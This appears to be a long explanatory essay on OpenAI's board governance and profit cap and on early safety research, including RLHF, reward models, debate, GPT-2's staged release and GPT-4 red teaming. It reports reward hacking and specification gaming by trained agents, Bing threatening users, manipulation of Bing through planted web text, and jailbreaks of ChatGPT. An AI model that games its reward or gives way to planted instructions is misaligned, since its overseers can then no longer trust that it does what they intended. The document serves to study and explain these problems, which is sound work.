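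The directors' legal duty was to the charity's purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI put a warning about this at the start of its contracts with investors and employees (OpenAI, 2019). The investors and employees agreed that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI later advised investors on its website to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the mission if the directors betrayed it, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to them from former OpenAI staff, legal scholars and others.

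Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for instance on whether to pay out profits. Irpan (2020) asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* whether directors with stakes might still use their wealth to control the board's decisions.

The rule also had a gap because it covered shares but apparently not other ties. Hoffman's charitable foundation invested in the first round, and he sat on Microsoft's board. Karnofsky had family ties to Anthropic, and Zilis was close to Musk. All three could count as independent directors even though each had a personal reason to care how OpenAI fared against another company or person.

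### What the profit cap did

Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any return above that went to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment could therefore pay its investor up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive $2 billion, but if it earned $600 million, the nonprofit would receive nothing from it because the return was below the cap.

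The cap was partly a way to share wealth, but OpenAI also presented it as a safety measure. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, argued that a company whose shareholders can earn without limit has an incentive to risk releasing something catastrophic. A cap weakens that incentive only for gambles that would pay out above it. Suppose an investor can choose between a cautious plan that will certainly return $800 million and a reckless one with an even chance of returning $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $1.5 billion on average, and the investor prefers it. If returns are capped at $1 billion, it is worth only $500 million on average, and the investor prefers the cautious plan.

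Now suppose the company is much further from success, so that a cautious plan returns $100 million and a reckless plan has an even chance of returning $600 million or nothing. The reckless plan is worth $300 million on average, with or without the cap. OpenAI was in roughly this position up to 2023, since it was still losing money. The cap gave its investors little reason to be careful during those years, and would have given them a stronger one only once the company was enormously profitable.

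OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap, Fortune (2019) reported. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The best evidence of its cap is a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion total, or about seven times the investment.

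Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the $92 billion a target, and neither report calls it the cap. But a footnote in the memo had the figure growing by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which fits a contractual limit better than a forecast. If it was the cap, OpenAI kept its word about lower multiples but gave up much of the purpose of a cap, because at that rate $92 billion becomes about $190 billion after four years and $570 billion after ten. Irpan had asked in 2020 how anyone could know that the 100-fold limit would not later become 1,000-fold. OpenAI's public description of the design included no rule against raising a cap.

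Almost all of the nonprofit's own financial interest was in payouts above the caps. Not for Private Gain's *November update*, relying on press reports from 2023, puts its ordinary stake at about 2 per cent. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In*, an essay on the 2025 restructuring, cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old cap came to about $272 billion. If that covers all investors, and OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received around $728 billion. If OpenAI paid out $200 billion, which would still make it one of the world's most successful businesses, the nonprofit would have received about $4 billion. OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares in 2025.

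### Who would have decided that AGI was near

Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'*, published days before the board removed Altman. As far as outsiders know, DeepMind's agreement with Google left it unclear who would make that decision.

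Declaring AGI would have been a difficult decision for the directors because it would have cut off Microsoft, the company's largest investor, from its most valuable product while OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for computers. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to letting the board decide, but expected a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission. He also doubted that Microsoft would have agreed that OpenAI owed it no duties.

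The exclusion was also a poor protection against danger. A model that could help someone build a weapon but could not do most jobs was not AGI under the definition, so Microsoft could use it. The two companies removed the clause in 2026.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was meant to prevent a final sprint in which a lab with a slight lead might skip safety tests for fear of the lab behind it. If that lab offers help instead, the leader can take its time. This works as long as no third lab is close enough to threaten the lead.

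OpenAI never named anyone to judge whether the condition had been met. The decision presumably belonged to the board, since it controlled the company and the company's first duty was to the Charter. The directors would have needed to know how close a secretive competitor was to AGI, and the people best able to tell them were OpenAI's own researchers, who were trying to beat that competitor. The directors would also have had to decide whether the competitor was careful and had good values, and honest people could easily have found reasons to keep competing. The promise applied only if the other project came close "before we do", so a lab confident of winning never had to act on it. Since OpenAI would settle the details "in case-by-case agreements", the other lab also had to be willing to accept its help.

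Anthropic, with its safety-minded founders, was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* cites a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI launched ChatGPT largely because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. The launch did not break the promise, because a chatbot is not AGI and hardly anyone at the time could have shown that Anthropic was within two years of building it. But OpenAI's rush to get ahead of the lab it had most reason to trust is a bad sign for such a promise.

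The Charter's promise still had some value. OpenAI had warned investors in 2019 that it might merge with another organisation and leave them with nothing, which the directors of an ordinary company could hardly do. Not for Private Gain reports that Altman had named the freedom to stop competing as a benefit of nonprofit control. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI published new principles without the promise in April 2026. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

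### From nine directors to six

All these powers belonged to a small and changing group of people.

| Director | Main role outside the board | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Co-founder and largest donor | 2015 | February 2018 |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder, chief executive from 2019 | 2015 | November 2023 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and employee | By 2018 | November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | By 2018 | November 2023 |
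| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy | 2017 | Autumn 2021 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2018 | November 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | LinkedIn co-founder, Microsoft director | 2018 or early 2019 | March 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | By March 2019 | Stayed after November 2023 |
| Sue Yoon | Not an OpenAI employee | By March 2019 | Unclear |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's company Neuralink | 2020 | 2023 |
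| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | 2021 | Summer 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown policy researcher | September 2021 | November 2023 |

Sources differ on who sat on OpenAI's board in March 2019. TechCrunch listed Yoon as a director when OpenAI announced the new structure that month. The announcement now on OpenAI's website lists Zilis instead, and a footnote dates that list to the day of the announcement. Zilis joined in 2020, so OpenAI probably changed the page later.

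At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, three of whom worked for OpenAI. Hoffman and Zilis left that spring, and Hurd left in the summer to run for president. OpenAI did not replace any of them before November, so the remaining members were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from the company and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner from outside.

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the board "remains majority independent". That was true if "independent" meant from outside the company, since outsiders then held four of the seven seats. After Hurd left, they held three of six and could no longer win a vote without at least one employee, who would be voting on his own boss if the vote was about Altman. But the vacancies also weakened Altman's position. Dismissing him took four votes on a board of six. It would have taken five on a board of nine with six outsiders, some of whom were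 experienced executives who might have hesitated.

OpenAI had trouble keeping directors who understood AI, partly because such people tended to become involved with its competitors, as Karnofsky did. Hoffman co-founded a rival company two months after leaving the board. A director with no connection to the industry would have been easier to keep but less able to tell when a lab's leaders were playing down a risk.

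### What the directors were told

On paper, the board could stop OpenAI from building AGI. In the autumn of 2023, Platformer's reporter asked Toner on stage at a conference whether she would really do it, and she avoided the question. To use that power at the right moment, the directors had to know what the company was doing, and they usually relied on Altman to tell them.

Toner testified in 2026 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She said she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among*, 2026). Neither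 witness was neutral, but they had different reasons to criticise Altman, which makes their shared account somewhat more credible.

When Toner gave her account publicly in 2024, Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months.

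This is a reasonable defence of the launch. A board that meets a few times a year can't approve every new way of using an existing model, and OpenAI's leaders did not expect ChatGPT to be such a success. It is a much weaker defence of how OpenAI treated its directors. Emailing them the day before would have taken a few minutes and given them a chance to ask how the release might affect other labs. That question turned out to matter, because ChatGPT set off the kind of race that the Charter warned about.

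Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, who relied on a report in The Verge. McCauley also described the incident to the jury. *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*, in The Next Web, reports that McCauley's testimony concerned the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. The Mendocino Voice (2026) mentions GPT-4 Turbo in its trial report, but not India.

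Musk's lawyer contended that Altman then released the model without a review, but Murati's reported testimony covers only what he told her. Even if no unsafe model was released, the incident is stronger evidence against the design than the ChatGPT launch. Murati ran OpenAI's technical work and could check such a claim with the company's lawyers, but an outside director would probably have believed it, because the internal safety board was supposed to reassure the directors.

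McCauley testified that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati, a senior executive who saw Altman constantly, complained that he told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. But she wanted him to stay as chief executive, so her evidence was not an attempt to justify his removal. She had the same complaint as the directors, which suggests that their difficulty with him was not just a personal quarrel.

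### Staff, computers and shares

A board that cannot rely on its chief executive for information needs other sources. OpenAI's directors could talk to Brockman and Sutskever, who both worked under Altman, and to any employee willing to take the risk. After November 2023, according to its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI added a whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a board committee on mission and strategy. OpenAI presents these as improvements, which suggests that the earlier board lacked them or had weaker versions.

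The nonprofit had hardly any staff to investigate for it. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employee at the nonprofit before March 2026, nor of any grants or research it had produced. As Microsoft's chief executive, he is not the best witness to this, and *Not for Private Gain* mentions that the nonprofit did make grants. But donations had almost stopped by 2021, so the money for any staff would have had to come from the company they were watching or from what remained of earlier gifts. Half a dozen people with technical and legal training, and a right to see test results and release plans, would have cost a few million dollars a year. That was a trivial sum by 2021, and the directors could have made such a team a condition of accepting Microsoft's money.

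The directors also did not control the computers OpenAI used to train its models. Microsoft owned them, and OpenAI needed more every year. Formally, OpenAI could spend Microsoft's first $1 billion as it saw fit, but its need for more money gave Microsoft continuing leverage, Understanding AI argues. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, testified that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 per cent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit arm. He acknowledged that this gave Microsoft effective approval rights over major corporate transactions, GeekWire reported.

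OpenAI denies that Microsoft ever controlled it. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and Wetter said it had never turned down a request for approval. Nadella testified that Microsoft was also "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build a second supercomputer for its own researchers. So Microsoft probably could not have ordered OpenAI to release a dangerous model, but it could limit the board's options without giving orders. A merger with a safer rival, which the Charter envisaged, would surely have been a major transaction, and OpenAI's managers were unlikely to propose one that they expected their main supplier to block.

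Finally, the directors needed the cooperation of employees, and OpenAI had used the nonprofit to recruit them. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* describes a brief in which former employees recounted a staff meeting around the end of 2020, about when Amodei's group was leaving. According to the brief, Altman said there that the nonprofit's oversight was "critical" to putting safety above short-term profit. Some people therefore joined because they wanted the board to have this oversight.

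By the autumn of 2023, employees also had a great deal of money at stake. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares that would value it at up to $90 billion. A decision to halt research or help a competitor could have wiped out much of that value. Every employee had signed a contract accepting this risk, and the directors had the right to impose the loss. But employees could still leave, and another company with enough computers could hire them. The directors faced this problem when they dismissed Altman that November.

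## What safety researchers inside DeepMind and OpenAI produced

OpenAI's directors could in principle stop a dangerous project, but they could not make AI systems safer themselves. DeepMind and OpenAI both employed researchers to do that. Their best-known result was a way of training AI on people's judgements, which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

### Why join a lab?

Safety researchers had practical reasons to work at a lab. The labs had the most advanced models, the computers to retrain them, and engineers who knew how to keep a large training run from failing. Academics had far fewer resources, even those who had won one of the 2015 safety grants. A lab could also put a successful method into a product, where customers would soon find its faults. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this kind of feedback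 essential for improving alignment techniques. They admitted that work on current systems did not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman ones.

Much of the early agenda came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they avoided discussing superintelligence because they thought it encouraged vague speculation. They used the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera, which is a case of reward hacking. It should also treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but nobody has time to advise it on every object it finds. Getting good behaviour from so little supervision is the problem of scalable oversight.

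*Timeline of DeepMind* lists a "big red button" project from June 2016, which aimed to stop a learning system from learning to resist human interruption. DeepMind hired Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into a safety group, but Business Insider could not establish when the group began. Legg was the senior figure in DeepMind's safety work.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei managed the early safety research, and Christiano joined him full-time in 2017. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that Geoffrey Irving arrived in mid-2017, built a larger team to train language models on human feedback, and later left for DeepMind. Christiano also recalled that he took over the team until he left at the start of 2021, and that Leike, who had moved to OpenAI from DeepMind, succeeded him.

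### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, usually from a formula that a programmer has written. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows a good formula for how clean a table is. A person could score the system's actions instead, but such systems may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of the two labs, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

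The method has three parts that run at the same time. The agent, the system being trained, acts in a game or simulation. Every so often, a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second network, the reward model, scores the agent's behaviour and adjusts its scoring to fit all the choices so far, while the agent practises to raise its score. People then compare the agent's newer behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

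Fitting the reward model requires a formula that connects scores with choices. Suppose the reward model's scores add up to a for the first clip and b for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between a and b matters. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If a is larger by 1, it is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73 per cent, and if a is larger by 2, it is about 88 per cent. Chess ratings use the same idea to turn a difference in points into a chance of winning.

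Training then changes the reward model to make people's actual choices more probable. The error for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. If the model gives the first clip a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, the error is 0.31 if the person picks that clip and 1.31 if they pick the other, so surprising choices change the model more. Because people make mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 73 per cent prediction to about 71.

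The researchers usually trained three reward models together and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They hoped to learn more from each answer this way, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. On most tasks, contractors made the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description, typically taking three to five seconds for each. The agent never saw the task's real reward, which the researchers used only to measure its performance. After 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. Results on Atari were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking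 another car. It never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the flip was less elegant when the team instead spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand.

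The evidence was thinner than these results suggest, because the researchers ran each task only once with real human feedback and judged the backflips and two of the robotics tasks themselves. But the method clearly worked on several quite different problems, and they estimated that an Atari run cost only about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage.

At that price, a university could have done the experiment. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He had thought of using simulated feedback, but Amodei persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The labs brought together people who wanted to try the idea, but the work didn't yet require a frontier model.

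The project also produced early examples of how the method fails. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that helped the judges see depth. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent that hacked its reward in the table-tennis game Pong after people stopped giving feedback early in training. It hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win the point, because the reward model was scoring situations that nobody had judged and scored them too high.

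### From Reddit posts to InstructGPT

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text, which teaches them to imitate bad writing as well as good. Human comparisons offered a way to train them towards good writing, but Christiano's 2017 prototype at OpenAI was not promising enough to expand. In a summarisation project that followed, the model mostly copied passages from the original, and the contractors liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor.

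In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained the contractors more carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors came to agree with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to them and trained language models to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

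In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those written by Reddit users. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the gain came from longer summaries. After the team corrected for length, people still preferred the summaries of its 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65 per cent of the time, roughly five points less than before.

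The study also measured what happens when a system is trained too heavily to raise its reward model's score. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries. To limit this, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward when the new model moved away from the original one. The penalty was β log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the new and original models give to a summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely as the original to write a summary, the penalty is about 2.3β.

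This work was harder to do outside a lab. Training the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single GPU, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labour. Nobody outside OpenAI could have retrained its models in this way without its permission.

By 2022 the researchers could also use requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each request, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The team fitted a reward model to those pairs and used it to train GPT-3. They called the result InstructGPT, and the general method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

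The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The final stage of training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

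InstructGPT had learned to answer requests, while GPT-3 had learned to continue a text and might respond to a request with more requests. This didn't make the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model more knowledgeable than a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. In tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 model of the same size. People's preferences are therefore an imperfect guide to whether a model's answers are true.

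InstructGPT was also not much harder to misuse. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said they had matched the model to the preferences of this group, working under OpenAI's instructions, and not to human values in general.

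*A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) describes RLHF as still in use, both to keep chatbots safe and to make them better at ordinary tasks such as planning and summarising. Labs have also added other kinds of feedback, including judgements by AI systems and automatic checks of mathematics and code. They publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to tell how much of the training still depends on human comparisons.

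### Test environments, debate and help for human judges

DeepMind's safety researchers did much of their other work on what they called specification, which means stating a goal so that a system pursuing it does what its designers want. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* names specification as one of three areas of technical safety, along with robustness (coping with unexpected conditions) and assurance (being able to monitor and control a system).

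In 2017 Leike and colleagues released a set of small grid worlds for testing safety problems. The agent in each world receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures whether it behaved as the designers wanted. An agent that earns a high reward and a low hidden score has exploited a gap between the two. Krakovna collected cases of this from other people's experiments, under the name specification gaming. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the robot turned the red block over instead of stacking it.

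These two projects needed little from a lab beyond salaries, and they gave researchers shared examples and a vocabulary for a problem that many had met and treated as an ordinary bug. But a toy world with a few dozen squares is weak evidence of how an advanced system would behave, and a list of cases doesn't show how common the problem is.

OpenAI's researchers put more effort into what happens when people can no longer judge an AI's work. A contractor can tell which of two backflips is better, but probably can't do the same for two power station designs. Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone might recognise it once the opposing system points it out. Debate works only if lies are harder than the truth to defend to a human judge, which may not be true for some questions.

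Other proposals give the judge an assistant. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, suggested using systems trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. OpenAI researchers tried something similar in 2021 by training a model to summarise whole books. Contractors cannot easily judge a summary of a book they have not read, so the model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries. All these methods still learn from human judgements, which is why Christiano considered RLHF a first step towards them.

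### A safety method that made AI easier to sell

A chatbot that follows instructions is both easier to control and a better product, which Ouyang and colleagues presented as good news. Companies have a reason to skip safety work if it makes a model less useful, but a method that barely reduces usefulness is likely to spread. They wrote that for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, which would hardly reassure someone who wanted AI to progress more slowly.

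Christiano defended the work on RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers have to try basic solutions before they can make progress on harder ones. In his view, it is difficult to persuade anybody that RLHF will eventually fail if nobody has built it, and a real system may fail in ways that theorists didn't expect. Debate and similar methods need the same machinery. On the harm, he thought RLHF had mattered little to the labs' income so far, and that somebody else would soon have developed it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

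He also argued that keeping models awkward to use would have gained less time than it seemed. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and then reacted more abruptly when they learned what it could do. He thought most useful safety research would come once systems were close to dangerous, so a slower start followed by a faster finish might be worse than steady progress.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed sharply in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. He also doubted that others would have developed the method anyway, because the only other lab he knew of that had built a comparable training system was Anthropic,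 whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

That last claim was too strong, since DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Irving had worked on Sparrow after leaving OpenAI, so it is poor evidence that people with no connection to the safety teams would have done the same. Christiano's example was instead John Schulman. He believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he thought Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if colleagues had warned him of the commercial effects.

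Much of the argument concerned how well a chatbot would have worked without RLHF. Christiano thought OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training ChatGPT to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success mainly to easy access, the conversational format, and the public's ignorance of how much language models had improved. In OpenAI's earlier experiments comparing the two methods, contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human answers. This is a clear advantage, though people can consistently prefer an answer that is only slightly better.

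A chatbot's occasional terrible answers may matter more to a company than its average ones. Habryka found support for this in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten users. He cited a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". If Gwern was right, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. But Microsoft had not described the training, and Bing, unlike ChatGPT, also searched the web, where users planted text to manipulate it.

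RLHF did not make ChatGPT reliable either. Scott Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI had applied the best techniques it knew, yet users could still trick its chatbot into giving forbidden answers, for instance by writing in a silly style. Some critics feared that RLHF would hide problems by teaching models to avoid whatever looks bad to a judge, as the robot hand had done in 2017. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models that lacked this training, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports a distinction between relying on RLHF as OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, which is not enough for alignment, and using it as one part of a larger plan.

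Christiano and Habryka's estimates of the damage were closer than they had sounded. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into AGI and that there was a small chance of a much worse race. Neither based these numbers on a model, and both were estimating the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to RLHF would be smaller.

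Habryka worried at least as much about the number of companies entering the field, and about Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the labs. Measuring the delay in weeks does not account for these concerns.

The claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway also weakens the case for its benefits. If safety researchers only brought the method forward by a year or two, they brought forward both the products and the chance to study harder problems, and the value of their work depends on how well they used the extra time. Christiano conceded that the objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models as capable as GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on one of GPT-3's smaller versions, and had underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about a hundred. He acknowledged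 that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas that suited smaller models.

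## What safety staff changed in the labs' decisions

Human-feedback research changed how OpenAI trained its models, but a company can adopt a safety team's method and still ignore its advice. Researchers who wanted a lab to hold back a model, test it for longer or give them more computers usually had no vote and had to persuade the executives in charge. They could offer skills the lab needed and threaten to leave.

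### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a short opening for a page or more of mostly coherent text. Researchers often published a trained model with the paper about it, so that others could check the work and build on it. But OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the lab, including fake news, impersonation and automated spam and abuse.

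The people who wanted this restraint hardly had to lobby anyone. Seven people wrote the announcement, including Dario Amodei, who directed OpenAI's research, Sutskever, and Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy. They thanked Brockman and McCauley for comments on drafts, so at least one outside director knew of the plan in advance. OpenAI also gave up little by showing restraint in February 2019, because it had no product to sell and would not create its commercial arm until the following month.

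The authors called the decision an experiment and were not sure it was right. They knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May they settled on a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and watching for misuse after each. Selected partners got the biggest models early to study them.

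| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released | The situation by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Other groups had released larger models |

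When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain it to write propaganda. A Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The lack of detected misuse might mean that the delay worked, but it more likely means that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much use to propagandists.

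The nine months produced only a weak defence. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system might need 99.9 per cent accuracy or more. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector was wrong about 5 per cent of both human and machine posts, it would correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. More than four-fifths of the flagged posts would be human-written.

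Without Amodei, Clark and their colleagues, OpenAI would probably have published everything in February instead of releasing the full model nine months later. They probably delayed public access by only about six months, however, because two researchers from Brown University released their own version in August. CSET, the Georgetown research group where Toner worked, describes another replicator, Connor Leahy, who announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. He later changed his mind.

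The staff had more effect on other developers, at least for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, declined to release a large GPT-2 chatbot, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of a similar system. Critics opposed withholding models. The day after the GPT-2 announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for full release because hardly anyone had yet argued for it carefully. Four years later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described staged release as still contested but still recommended by some. As an example of how easily the method fails, it noted that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering controlled access.

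OpenAI never released GPT-3 for others to download, and from 2020 customers paid to use it on OpenAI's computers. This allowed the lab to cut off abusers, but it also protected the business. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons to withhold even the model's size. Once secrecy had become profitable, it was no longer good evidence that safety staff were influencing the lab's decisions.

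### The seven months before GPT-4

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and recruited more than 50 outside experts for red teaming, or attacking a system to find its flaws. After an early version gave one expert instructions for making a dangerous chemical at home, OpenAI collected extra training data so that the released version would refuse such requests.

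OpenAI also used one copy of GPT-4 to help train another. The first copy classified the second's answers under written rules, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one, a harmful answer or a harmless one. OpenAI added this classification to the reward from human feedback, so the model could lose reward both for helping to build a bomb and for refusing an innocent question. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests, though users could still trick it into answering them.

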